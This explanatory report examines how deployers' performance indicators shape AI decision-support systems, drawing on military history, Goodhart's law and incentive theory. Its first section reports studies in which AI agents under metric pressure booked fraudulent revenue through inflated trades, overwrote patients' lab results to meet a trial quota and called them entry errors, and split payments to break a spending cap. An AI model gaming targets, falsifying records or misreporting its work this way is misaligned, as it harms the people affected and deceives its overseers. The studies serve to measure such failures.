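# How Deployers' Performance Indicators Shape What AI Decision-Support Systems Optimize

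## What does an AI decision-support system optimize, and who decides?

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and offers information, rankings or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates the use of such systems to the 1970s, when programmers wrote long decision trees by hand and added expert knowledge over time. With machine learning, developers now train the software on large volumes of data, from which it learns patterns that programmers did not specify.

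*AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) describes how a military version might work. Analysts ask for targets in an area. The software combines intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts, and returns a ranked list with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian damage for each target. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it, and the software pairs available platforms with munitions. A commander still authorizes the attack, but the ranking has already influenced which target the commander is asked to consider.

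The organization that buys or adopts such a system and uses it in its own work is the deployer. European Union law uses the word in much the same way: under the European Commission's *Article 3* text of the AI Act, a deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, while a provider develops one, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. (A ministry that commissions its own system can be both.)

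Deployers judge their systems by performance indicators that are easy to count, such as targets processed per day, minutes per decision or number of users. The results they ultimately want, such as an enemy that can no longer fight or a patient who recovers, are usually harder to measure, so the indicators serve as proxies. The questions are when a proxy diverges from the intended result, and how a deployer's choice of proxy affects the software and the people who work with it.

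### Six functions

There is no single agreed definition of an AI decision-support system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe the military kind by six functions:

- **Ingest.** The software takes in data of many kinds, such as imagery, weather reports and readiness figures, and keeps them in one up-to-date knowledge base.
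- **Generate.** It produces information for a particular user. A logistics planner might get a list of the units most likely to run short of ammunition.
- **Enable.** Users build their own displays and workflows, for example one in which several steps run in parallel.
- **Automate.** Once a person has approved a strike, the software sends the target information and fire orders to the artillery unit.
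- **Share.** It passes parts of the knowledge base to other authorized users, filtering by classification and need to know.
- **Interface.** It exchanges data directly with older systems, such as the one that the Army and Marine Corps use to command artillery, so nobody has to retype anything.

The ranking happens mostly under "generate", but a deployer can attach an indicator to any of the six. The best-known result that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report is that in 2022 an Army corps using the Maven Smart System, the most prominent US example, did targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. That comparison measures the labor saved but not whether the corps chose better targets.

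### Training, settings and staff

When people say that a system "optimizes" something, they may mean its training, its configuration, or what the staff who work with it are trying to achieve. The deployer influences all three.

In training, a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, $\theta$, to make some quantity as large or as small as it can. That quantity is the objective function. In the simplest case the developer has $n$ past examples $x_i$, each with a label $y_i$ that records the right answer, and the procedure looks for the $\theta$ that minimizes

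$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's answer and $\ell$ is a penalty for missing the label. What the label leaves out, the training leaves out too. If $y_i$ records whether an analyst confirmed a target, the model gets better at predicting confirmation, whatever the target was worth. Wood and colleagues quote the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, for whom the right thing for an AI agent to do is "defined by the objective that we provide to the agent". The "we" covers more than one party. Engineers normally write the penalty, but the labels may come from the deployer's own records.

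Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical failure in which a system learns to rank easy-to-confirm, low-value targets above high-value ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose training awards one point per confirmed target. Analysts can confirm a truck park nine times in ten and a hidden command post three times in ten, so the truck park earns 0.9 points on average and the command post 0.3. If the command post is worth five times as much to the campaign, its expected value is 1.5 and the truck park's is 0.9, but training still pushes truck parks up the list.

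Settings are applied after training and don't change the model itself. A common one is the threshold, the score below which the software reports nothing. Some British police forces disregard live facial recognition matches that score below 0.6, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Raising a threshold removes false matches, but usually removes some true ones too.

A separate British system, which compares a suspect's picture with more than 19 million custody photos, shows how an indicator can change this setting. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which reduced the bias significantly.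 The share of searches that returned a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed the order the following month. The number of leads therefore helped determine how the software ran, without any retraining. But a lead is a proxy for a correctly identified suspect, and the reported figures don't show how many of the lost leads were correct.

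In systems built on large language models, a setting can be a sentence of plain English. In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run six firms in a simulated coffee trade. The researchers saw no misconduct when they told the agents to maximize net income. In shorter runs, they told the two coffee roasters that the board had set a $20,000 revenue target, that revenue was the only metric that counted, and that they would be replaced if they missed the target. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, they traded goods back and forth at inflated prices in all three runs. In one run, each sold the other 30 kg of roasted coffee at about 60 times the market price and booked $30,000 of revenue. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the rival roaster, no such trade went through. Adding one sentence that either warned of an audit or banned fraud stopped the inflated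 trades.

The experiment had only three runs per pairing, and it can't separate the effect of the target from that of the threat because the prompt combined them. A variant in the same study is more useful to a buyer because it suggests that the way an indicator is computed can matter as much as the choice of indicator. Sugiura and colleagues replaced the revenue target with a net-income target and varied only the accounting rule. The two GPT-6 Astra firms inflated their income in all three runs when the books closed without a fresh valuation of stock, but in only one run when the rules required overpriced stock to be written down at the end.

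*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 tasks tied to a performance indicator. The share of runs with serious violations ranged from 0% to 62.8% depending on the model. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. The agent met the quota by overwriting the laboratory results of the other 25, calling the original values data entry errors. Li and colleagues deliberately built loopholes into some scenarios, and they caution that the rates don't predict how often such violations happen in deployment.

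*EAIR* (2026) adds a case in which more pressure did not improve the result. Groups of agents handled simulated customer contacts under a $40 quarterly cap on compensation. Stronger wording, dashboard consequences and warnings from a manager raised the average payout from $62.83 to $71.96, while success on the service target stayed at 7.3%. In 47 of the 60 episodes, the agents broke the cap through several payments that were each within the rules. The agents in these three studies acted on their own, whereas a decision-support system leaves the action to a person. The results are therefore evidence that a stated indicator can change what a model does without retraining, but weaker evidence about how often advice goes wrong.

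Usage targets can also lead staff to pad their use of an AI system. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. Query counts bunched at the minimum, and 31% of queries were repeats or unrelated to work. The company later revised the incentives and cut the target to 100. Because branches made the change at different times, the researchers could estimate its effect. Queries fell by 30%, with repeated or off-task queries accounting for about 90% of the drop, and monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that Amazon shut down an internal leaderboard of AI use after staff padded their numbers.

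A bad indicator can therefore do harm through people alone, even if nobody trained the model on it. If a headquarters with a new AI system starts striking many minor targets, the cause might be the labels, the threshold or officers trying to meet a daily number, and each has a different remedy. Armed forces classify much of how their systems work, as Wood and colleagues point out, so outsiders often can't identify the cause from the public record.

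### "Are we doing things right?"

The US armed services use separate terms for measures of work and measures of results. *Operation Assessment* (April 2026), a manual from the Air Land Sea Space Application (ALSSA) Center that five services share, defines a measure of performance (MOP) as "an indicator to gauge how well an action is executed". It defines a measure of effectiveness (MOE) as an indicator of change in "a current system state", which staff find by comparing observations over time. "System" here means the situation that a force wants to change, such as an enemy air defense network or a town, not software.

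ALSSA pairs measures of performance with the question "Are we doing things right?" and measures of effectiveness with "Are we doing the right things?" It notes that the correct measures of performance are typically simple to choose, while the correct measures of effectiveness are typically challenging to choose. An organization short of time will therefore tend to end up with more measures of performance.

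Throughput measures, which record how much work a unit does or how fast, are one kind of MOP. Examples are the number of targets nominated per day and the length of the US joint air tasking cycle, the planning process for air strikes, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put at 72 hours and hope to shorten. Another MOP is the share of nominated targets that turn out to be what the analyst thought they were. It measures quality, or whether staff did the task to standard, and may well fall as throughput rises. A deployer that moves from counting nominations to checking their accuracy has improved its indicators, but it is still measuring its own work.

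An outcome measure shows whether the situation the work was meant to change has changed. An MOE is supposed to do this, but a measure can be called an MOE without doing it. One of ALSSA's examples is the monthly number of tips to a telephone hotline, which could rise because residents trust the security forces more or because there are more insurgents to report. Even a well-chosen MOE only compares the present with the past, so it can't by itself show what would have happened without the operation. ALSSA treats the cause of a change as a separate question and urges caution about it.

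### An air-superiority plan

The manual gives an example of how measures should follow from a plan. The example has an objective at the top, then an effect that would help achieve it, then a task meant to produce that effect.

| Level | ALSSA's example |
|---|---|
| Objective | Air superiority around the capital city by phase 4 |
| Effect | Enemy air forces there down to less than 30% by phase 3.2 |
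| Measures of effectiveness | Change since the end of phase 2 in: contacts with the adversary; the adversary's momentum in combat; pessimistic signals from one adversary to another; enemy combat patrols; contacts with forces of platoon size or larger |
| Task | Air interdiction missions against enemy airfields through phase 3 |
| Measures of performance | Change in: friendly interdiction sorties against the airfields; friendly surveillance tracks of enemy aircraft |

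The effect concerns enemy air forces, but a platoon is a ground unit of a few dozen soldiers, so counting encounters with platoons doesn't show how many aircraft can fly. Pessimistic messages are at best a sign of morale. "Contacts" and "combat patrols" could generously be read to include aircraft, but the wording doesn't require it. All five measures repeat, almost word for word, a generic list that ALSSA gives a page or two earlier for an unnamed "City A". The sixth item on that list is roadside bombs, so someone seems to have copied a template for ground fighting into an air plan.

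The measures could mislead in both directions. If the ground front moved away from the capital, contacts and patrols would fall, and the plan would seem to be working even if every enemy aircraft were intact. If the strikes destroyed the enemy's air force and its infantry attacked in response, the plan would seem to be failing by the same measures.

Only the surveillance tracks measure enemy aircraft directly, and ALSSA lists them as a measure of performance. They are a poor substitute for the missing measure of effectiveness (MOE), because the number of tracks depends both on how many aircraft the enemy flies and on how hard friendly forces look for them. A measure that fits the effect would be something like the number of enemy aircraft able to fly from bases near the capital, as a percentage of the number at the end of phase 2. The example doesn't specify what the 30% is a percentage of.

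This is a teaching example that no commander used in a campaign. The manual also has a better example, a naval one, in which the effect is that the enemy doesn't dispute control of a territory, and staff track the frequency, amount and location of incidents with enemy submarines, ships and aircraft. Still, the air plan was published in a manual on choosing measures, which is some evidence that reviewers easily miss a mismatch.

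Suppose the staff buys a target-nomination system, which proposes objects or people to attack, to help with the airfield task. The natural indicator is the number of airfield targets nominated per day, which is further from the effect than any indicator in the table. A nomination has to lead to a sortie, the sortie has to damage the airfield, and the damage has to keep aircraft on the ground. ALSSA's reasons why a completed task may achieve nothing apply along the whole chain. The airfields may have been the wrong targets, the crews may have struck them badly, or the enemy may have moved its aircraft before the attack.

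## What happened in past wars when output was counted instead of results?

Staffs in real campaigns have relied for years on indicators like those in ALSSA's airfield plan, and in a few cases someone later used the records to check the results.

### Guns on merchant ships

Early in the Second World War, enemy aircraft seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. The British put anti-aircraft guns on some of the ships, although other units needed the guns too. The gun crews had little training, and officials argued for nearly a year about whether the program was worth it. The first figures looked bad because the ships shot down the attacker in only about 4% of attacks.

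Analysts then realized that they had measured the wrong thing. The guns were there to protect the ships, so they needed to compare the losses of ships that fired at an attacker with those of ships that had no gun or didn't use it. *Anti-Submarine Warfare* (2018), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, reports that firing back cut the chance of being sunk by level bombing from 25% to 10%, with similar results for dive-bombing. Gunfire that missed could still keep an aircraft at a distance and spoil its aim. At these rates, guns would bring down about four aircraft in 100 attacks and save 15 ships. The analysts judged that the guns were worth having if they cut the chance of sinking by more than half, so the ships kept them.

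Ships didn't fire or hold their fire at random, which weakens the comparison. A ship caught by surprise may have had no time to shoot or turn away, so some of the gap may reflect differences in warning time. The measured reduction was a factor of 2.5 and the break-even point was 2, which leaves little room for error.

The first indicator used for anti-torpedo nets overstated their value. Merchant ships hung these nets from booms, and they stopped 85% of one type of German torpedo and 20% of another. Given the mix of torpedoes that U-boats carried, and the quarter of the ship that the nets didn't cover, the protection came to 44%, but only when the nets were in the water. The Allies fitted about 600 ships. Analysts later looked at 25 of them that U-boats had torpedoed, and found that 12 did not have their nets in use at the time. Ten had their nets in use, which saved the equivalent of between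 three and four of those ships with their cargoes. Fitting the nets had cost about twice as much as those ships and cargoes were worth, before maintenance.

Even a count of ships lost can mislead if it is taken per attack rather than as a share of the convoy. According to Naval Gazing, U-boats sank about the same number of ships per attack whatever the size of the convoy, which made large convoys look no safer. But three ships are 10% of a convoy of 30 and only 5% of a convoy of 60. Large convoys were also only slightly easier to find, so putting the same ships into fewer convoys did not lead to more attacks on each one. This analysis settled the argument in favor of large convoys.

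### The body count

In 1964, American advisers to the South Vietnamese navy began to judge coastal patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched each month. According to the officer who commanded the patrols, whom Moïse cites in *The War in Numbers*, the pressure for more searches pushed crews toward crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly, and away from waters where they were more likely to find insurgents. Crews could raise their count this way without falsifying anything.

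The body count had a larger role, because American strategy depended on it. Washington never allowed large ground invasions of Laos or North Vietnam, so Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the US headquarters in Saigon, pinned much of its hope on attrition. In simplified form, the theory was

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + R_t - L_t$$

where $S_t$ is communist strength in South Vietnam in month $t$, $R_t$ is the number of new fighters and $L_t$ is losses. Beyond the "crossover point", where losses exceed new fighters, the enemy should shrink and eventually give up. MACV based its figure for $L_t$ mainly on bodies that troops counted on the battlefield. For every 100 bodies it added 28 further losses, and by 1967 it added 35, for fighters it assumed would die of their wounds or never fight again. An invented body therefore entered the estimate as 1.35 enemy losses.

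Body counts in Vietnam could go wrong in many ways. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a dissertation by a US Army officer, lists double-counting, guesswork, exaggeration and difficult terrain. H. Norman Schwarzkopf, who led a battalion in Vietnam and later commanded US forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, recalled that people would radio him after a battle for the body count. When he said he didn't know it, they would tell him to make one up, and eventually he would say something like 250 so they would stop asking.

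Officers had strong reasons to report high body counts. MACV pressed unit commanders for them, and Moïse writes that officers who failed to report them hurt their chances of promotion. In the 1970 *Study on Military Professionalism*, quoted in *Vietnam War body count controversy*, junior officers described quotas and orders to go back and recount until they had enough. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, points to short tours. Field officers generally held a command for six or twelve months, which was too short to build up a local government or win much trust in a village. The body count was the one number they could reliably raise in that time, so they went looking for fights at the expense of pacification, the effort to secure the countryside and tie it to the government. Some commanders resisted. HistoryNet quotes General Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division,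 telling an interviewer that he didn't know his division's body count and didn't much care.

Operation Speedy Express is probably the worst case. The 9th Division, under Major General Julian Ewell, reported 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. Troops may have counted civilians, made numbers up, or killed fighters whose comrades carried off the weapons, and we can't tell which from the ratio alone. Pacification officials were furious and said the operation had undone years of work. Ewell later received a promotion and a higher command. In 1970 the Army's own general counsel investigated whether the body count encouraged troops to break the rules on whom they could attack, and found "a certain inescapable logic" to the accusation.

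Counts could also mislead when units reported them honestly. During Operation Attleboro in late 1966, US units reported 1,016 casualties in a communist division northwest of Saigon, and the American commander was very satisfied. According to Daddis, the division then declined to fight, withdrew toward Cambodia and came back when the Americans had left, with its political hold on the villages intact.

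Some scholars partly defend the body count. Daddis calls it too simple to say that the Army measured success only by bodies, and notes that counting them made sense against North Vietnamese regiments in the mountains but was of little use for judging a village in the Mekong Delta. Askonas points out that MACV collected more than 180 metrics, and estimates that its total for enemy dead was off by no more than 15 or 20%. Moïse also thinks the total was roughly right.

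They give different reasons, however. Askonas argues that artillery and bombing accounted for the largest share of the count, and that staff assessed those deaths conservatively. Moïse says troops could seldom inspect bombed areas, so the many uncounted dead offset the deaths that officers invented. If Moïse is right, the total was accurate by luck, and the errors wouldn't have canceled out in each battalion's count, which MACV was using to compare battalions and their commanders. An accurate total also didn't make the strategy work, since, as Askonas points out, the communists could limit their losses by choosing when to fight.

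The enemy's remaining strength, $S_t$, would have been a better measure for a strategy of attrition. MACV did estimate it, but this did not help much, because the people making the estimates were under the same pressures and needed the result to be good. By the summer of 1967, the lowest figures its analysts could find any argument for were leading toward a total well above 400,000, while the published number was 297,000. According to Moïse, the chief of intelligence told his officers that headquarters would not accept anything higher. In October MACV removed militias and political workers from the total, which fell from 295,840 to 235,852. On January 31, 1968, as the communists launched the Tet Offensive, MACV listed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the South. By July it had raised its January figure to 93,501. Moïse thinks an honest estimate might have made the offensive less of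 a surprise.

### A computed score for hamlets

The Americans also tried to measure an outcome, control of the countryside. From 1967 the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) graded hamlets from A, where the government had essentially eliminated the insurgents and provided services, to E, where insurgents dominated at night. It put hamlets under open communist control in a separate category, VC (for Viet Cong, the insurgents in the South). By Moïse's figures, the share of hamlets graded A, B or C rose from 40% in January 1967 to 81% in January 1970, although the Americans changed the scoring method around the end of that period.

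Moïse describes two upward biases. Officers whose careers depended on progress could influence the grades, and the government sometimes failed to recognize a communist-held village as a hamlet, which left the village out of the count. He still considers the grades more realistic than the body count. Counting people instead of hamlets made the government's position look better, partly because whole communities had fled communist areas to escape American and South Vietnamese bombing and shelling. The share of people under government control could therefore rise without the government gaining a hamlet.

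At first, US district advisers graded by judgment. After two studies in 1968 found that the grades didn't always match conditions, a defense consulting firm designed a calculation to replace them. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, describe how it worked. Advisers and Vietnamese officials answered 169 questions on each hamlet's security, politics and economy, some monthly and some quarterly. A mainframe computer then took four steps:

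1. It sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. In each group it began by treating the five grades as equally likely, then adjusted the odds with each answer by Bayes's rule. After answers $q_1,\dots,q_m$, the probability of grade $k$ was
$$P(k \mid q_1,\dots,q_m) \propto \tfrac{1}{5}\prod_{j=1}^{m} P(q_j \mid k)$$
2. It gave A five points, B four, and so on down to one for E, and took the average weighted by those probabilities. The result was a continuous score from 1 to 5.
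3. It rounded that score to the nearest whole number.
4. It combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one overall grade. For a pair, it took the average and rounded down.

Planners saw only a hamlet's final letter grade. Suppose the computer assigns a hamlet a 60% chance of being an A in one group, a 29% chance of being a B and an 11% chance of being a C. The score is 4.49, which rounds to 4, a B. Move two percentage points from C to B and the score is 4.51, which rounds to 5, an A. If the hamlet already has a 5 in the group it is paired with, the pair's grade also changes from B to A.

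The calculation looked more objective than it was. The probabilities $P(q_j \mid k)$ came from a survey of field officers, whose answers varied widely. The designers threw out the most extreme answers and averaged the rest. Giving the grades evenly spaced points also assumed that the step from E to D was worth as much as the step from B to A, which nobody had shown.

Air planners used the grade, along with troop positions and enemy movements, to assign bombing missions. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to real-time intelligence, and corps commanders planned most of those attacks in advance against an allotted quota. Before 1968, planners had to answer detailed questions before assigning a sortie (one flight by one aircraft). As the air war grew, the military cut back the questions so planners could assign more sorties. Although the grade measured outcomes,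 the Air Force preferred to judge its performance by output, counting sorties flown and tons of bombs dropped.

Simply comparing bombed and unbombed hamlets can't show whether bombing made hamlets safer, because planners may have bombed places where the insurgency was already growing. Dell and Querubin instead compared hamlets whose scores fell just above and just below a rounding cutoff. These hamlets were nearly alike, but the ones below got a worse grade and more bombs. The computer had never saved the unrounded scores, so the two economists rebuilt them from probability tables in uncataloged papers at Fort McNair and from data tapes that survived because of a lawsuit against IBM.

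In the quarter after scoring, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a cutoff, against an average of 28%. There was no such gap before the scoring. Nor was there one for 1969, when the computer produced grades during a trial but nobody passed them on. Ground operations didn't jump at the cutoff either, which suggests that the grade affected hamlets mainly through bombing. Dell and Querubin then estimated the effect of bombing, in essence, as

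$$\text{effect of bombing} = \frac{\text{jump in the outcome at the cutoff}}{\text{jump in bombing at the cutoff}}$$

The table gives their estimates for a hamlet that goes from no bombing to the average amount between scoring and the US withdrawal.

| Outcome | Sample average | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Active Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 points |
| Active Viet Cong political organization | 25% | +25 points |
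| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 points |
| Local government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 points |
| Access to primary school | 88% | −16 points |

Bombing made things worse on every measure. The rise in guerrilla squads matters most because their members were local people, so it can't be explained only by insurgents arriving from elsewhere. The grades also created a feedback loop, in which bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its grade the next quarter and made more bombing likely.

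The sizes of the effects are much less certain than their direction. The jump in bombing at the cutoff was small, so the method scales up a small difference, and the standard error on the guerrilla-squad estimate is compatible with anything from about 5 to 49 points. The estimates apply only to hamlets that planners bombed because of a grade. Planners would have bombed important targets anyway when they had good intelligence, and the study can't measure what those strikes achieved. About four-fifths of the observations are near the two highest cutoffs, so there is less evidence for the least secure hamlets. Many of the outcomes also come from the HES questionnaires, which advisers might have slanted, although military records and opinion surveys show the same pattern. The result may not hold in every war. Dell and Querubin cite a study of Chechnya that found fewer insurgent attacks from villages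 after Russian forces shelled them.

They also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between an Army region and a Marine region. The Army preferred to count bodies, days of large operations and ammunition fired, while the Marines counted their inputs to pacification, which were also mostly measures of their own work. On the Marine side, the Viet Cong attacked less, and residents thought better of both the Americans and their own government. But the two services also fought in different ways, so the comparison can't separate the effects of what they counted from the effects of what they did.

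Nobody seems to have run such a test during the war, though the data for one existed. Robert Komer, who directed the pacification agency that ran HES, wrote in 1970 that it might have to be academics who made full use of the data.

### Afghanistan

The coalition in Afghanistan also combined local reports into national assessments. *Embracing the Fog of War* (Connable, 2012), a book for the RAND Corporation, finds weaknesses in centralized, quantitative assessment in both its main cases, Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the war varied from place to place. It proposes "contextual assessment" instead, which keeps figures together with the local circumstances that explain them. The HES, for example, reduced 169 answers to one letter, so a planner couldn't tell from the grade whether a hamlet had a B because of guerrillas or because of its economy.

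By 2019 the NATO-led mission in Afghanistan had stopped assessing how many districts the government controlled. SIGAR, the US government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, had published the count in its quarterly reports, but the mission saw little value in it for the commander's decisions. The mission may have been right about that, but a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Connable's book *Embracing the Fog of War* gives wartime assessment two purposes, guiding strategists and showing taxpayers how the campaign is going. A district count can be too crude to help a commander and still be one of the few figures the public can use to judge a war.

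Counting operations or dead insurgents would have been a poor replacement. Dell and Querubin cite research in which Afghans harmed by the government's side became more favorable to the Taliban, while harm by the Taliban did not produce a matching shift the other way. Another study they cite linked civilian casualties caused by counterinsurgent forces to more insurgent violence over the following six weeks to six months in Afghanistan, but not in Iraq. A headquarters that applied one country's rule of thumb in the other would have misjudged what its operations were achieving.

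### When an output count is good enough

An output count can be a perfectly good indicator if somebody knows what each unit of output is worth. Allied analysts worked this out for anti-submarine aircraft in the Second World War. Take the bombing of U-boat bases. About 1,100 sorties did enough damage to cost the Germans some 15 U-boat months at sea. A U-boat on patrol sank about 0.8 ships a month, so the raids saved about 12 ships, or roughly one per 100 sorties. The same kind of reasoning gave comparable figures for other missions:

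| Use of aircraft | Ships saved per 100 sorties |
|---|---|
| Protecting convoys under threat of attack | about 30 |
| Escorting all convoys all the time | about 3 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats crossed to reach the Atlantic | 4 to 5 |
| Bombing U-boat bases | about 1 |

A commander with this table could learn something from sortie counts if each of the four missions was counted separately. A combined total would have been nearly useless, since one mission was worth about 30 times as much as another. It would also have rewarded flying whichever mission was easiest.

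A count of attacks does not measure how effective each attack is, and that can change quickly. British aircraft at first dropped depth charges set to explode at 100 feet, and about 1% of attacks killed the submarine. Analysts found that many U-boats were still at or near the surface when the charges fell. Crews changed the setting to 25 feet and stopped attacking boats that had been out of sight for more than 30 seconds. Naval Gazing reports that the share of attacks that killed a submarine then rose sevenfold.

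Opponents also change the value of an activity by adapting to it. In one patrol region, aircraft spent three-quarters of their hours close to shore and made most of their sightings there. The outer zone yielded about ten times as many sightings per hour flown, but an officer who looked only at total sightings might have sent even more aircraft inshore. When planners moved some of the flying outward, the submarines there grew more cautious, and the outer zone's advantage fell to about three to one. The move was still worthwhile, but an estimate from the month before would have overstated its benefit.

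In Vietnam, no one established how much a counted death contributed to winning the war, because the communists could replace their dead and decline to fight. Bombing near the hamlets that Dell and Querubin studied appears to have hurt the war effort, even though every extra sortie raised the Air Force's indicator. The incentives also differed from those in the wartime research on U-boats, where most of the work was done by civilian scientists whose promotion didn't depend on how many ships the guns saved. In Vietnam, as Askonas notes, the people who collected the body count were also judged by it. He thinks it would have stayed a useful measure if MACV had somehow collected it in secret.

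## Why do organizations choose indicators they know to be poor?

Many American officers in Vietnam knew that the body count was unreliable, but MACV kept using it. One explanation for bad indicators is that they look sound until people rely on them. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Economists define the money supply in several ways, and each country tended to pick the version that had followed national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the versions the banks had chosen. This account comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, and a central banking blog reposted it as *Goodhart's law* (2018).

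At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart offered a general rule that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). He later called this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's later, stronger restatement.

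Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, covers damage to the work being measured as well as to the indicator. Campbell argued that when people rely more heavily on a statistic to make decisions about society, they have more reason to falsify it, and it becomes more likely to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that it was supposed to track. Officers who invented bodies corrupted only the count, but those who sought out fights at the expense of pacification also harmed the campaign.

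Both laws explain how an organization could adopt a bad indicator by honest mistake, but not why it would keep one after seeing the problem. Goodhart's account suggests a reason. Authorities that have set a target often want to show that they met it, so they may tolerate manipulation. That fits MACV's low estimates of enemy strength before the Tet Offensive.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms that people tend to lump together as Goodhart's law.

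The simplest form of Goodhart's law is regressional. A proxy equals the goal plus some error, so picking the highest scores also selects for errors that raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better than average, but not by as much as their height suggests. If true worth and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, candidates who score 4 points above average will be worth only 2 points above average, on average. A buyer who knows this can lower their expectations to match and still do well by choosing the top scorers.

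Extremal failure happens when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's limit, so the damage is worse than the reading implies. This kind of failure is harder to anticipate because ordinary readings show no sign of it.

In causal failure, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the length of an AI model's answers as an example. Long answers may tend to be better because informative answers take more space, but if training rewards length, the model can write longer answers that are no better.

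Adversarial failure requires another party with its own aims. The usual example is a story from colonial India, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly untrue. In the story, British officials paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

An organization can reasonably adopt an indicator with a known random error, because a noisy ranking is better than none. But a buyer who has checked only for random error may wrongly think the indicator is safe. A test on past records measures how noisy the indicator was before anyone was rewarded for it, so it can't show what people will do once their promotions depend on it.

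### When staff have two tasks and managers can measure one

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when someone has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Suppose an analyst divides effort between proposing targets, $t_1$, and checking them, $t_2$. In a simplified version of their model, the analyst chooses both amounts to maximize

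$$w_1t_1+w_2t_2-\tfrac{1}{2}(t_1+t_2)^2$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the rewards for each task and the last term is the cost of effort to the analyst. Headquarters needs both tasks, so its benefit is $\sqrt{t_1t_2}$, which is zero if either is missing.

If headquarters rewards only proposals, with $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$, the analyst works on proposals up to $t_1=1$, where one more unit of effort costs as much as it earns. The analyst does no checking, so the benefit is 0 despite the hard work. If headquarters halves the reward for proposals and rewards checking equally, so that both rewards are 0.5, total effort falls to 0.5 and the analyst doesn't mind how to divide it. If the analyst puts 0.25 into each task, the benefit rises to 0.25 and headquarters is better off.

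But an organization can reward checking only if it can see whether checking happened. If it can't, then $w_2=0$, and in this model any bonus for proposals, however small, draws all the effort away from checking. Holmstrom and Milgrom propose a fixed wage instead. They assume, sensibly, that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as they are asked. If the analyst willingly supplies 0.4 units of effort for a salary, an even split gives a benefit of 0.2, which is more than any bonus for proposals could achieve.

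This all-or-nothing result depends on treating effort on the two tasks as interchangeable and checking as indispensable. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general rule. If the analyst puts some effort into both tasks and risk doesn't matter, the best reward for the measured task is

$$w_1=B_1-B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the gains to headquarters from a little more proposing and a little more checking. The fraction, which comes from the analyst's cost of effort, is the amount of checking lost for each extra unit of proposing. Suppose an extra unit of proposing is worth 1, an extra unit of checking is worth 3, and each unit of proposing displaces half a unit of checking. The best reward for proposing is then $1-3\times0.5=-0.5$, so headquarters should discourage proposals. If proposing made checking easier, the fraction would be negative and the best reward would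 be larger than 1.

Some ordinary contracts fit the theory. Homeowners seldom include a bonus for finishing on time in a remodeling contract, although delays can be very disruptive. Such bonuses are common in commercial construction, where Holmstrom and Milgrom think buyers can specify and monitor quality more easily. They were explaining already known patterns, so this supports the theory less than a successful prediction would.

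Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues (2020), in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a case closer to the body count. The Colombian military used strong incentives during its war against guerrillas, and soldiers killed innocent civilians and reported them as guerrillas. Colonels have more to gain from promotion than generals, so they should respond more to such incentives. While these incentives were in place, the killings were significantly more common where colonels commanded a larger share of the brigades and where civilian courts were weaker. In areas with more colonels, local judicial institutions also got worse, and security did not discernibly improve. The comparison between colonels and generals makes this better evidence about career incentives than the Vietnam anecdotes, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

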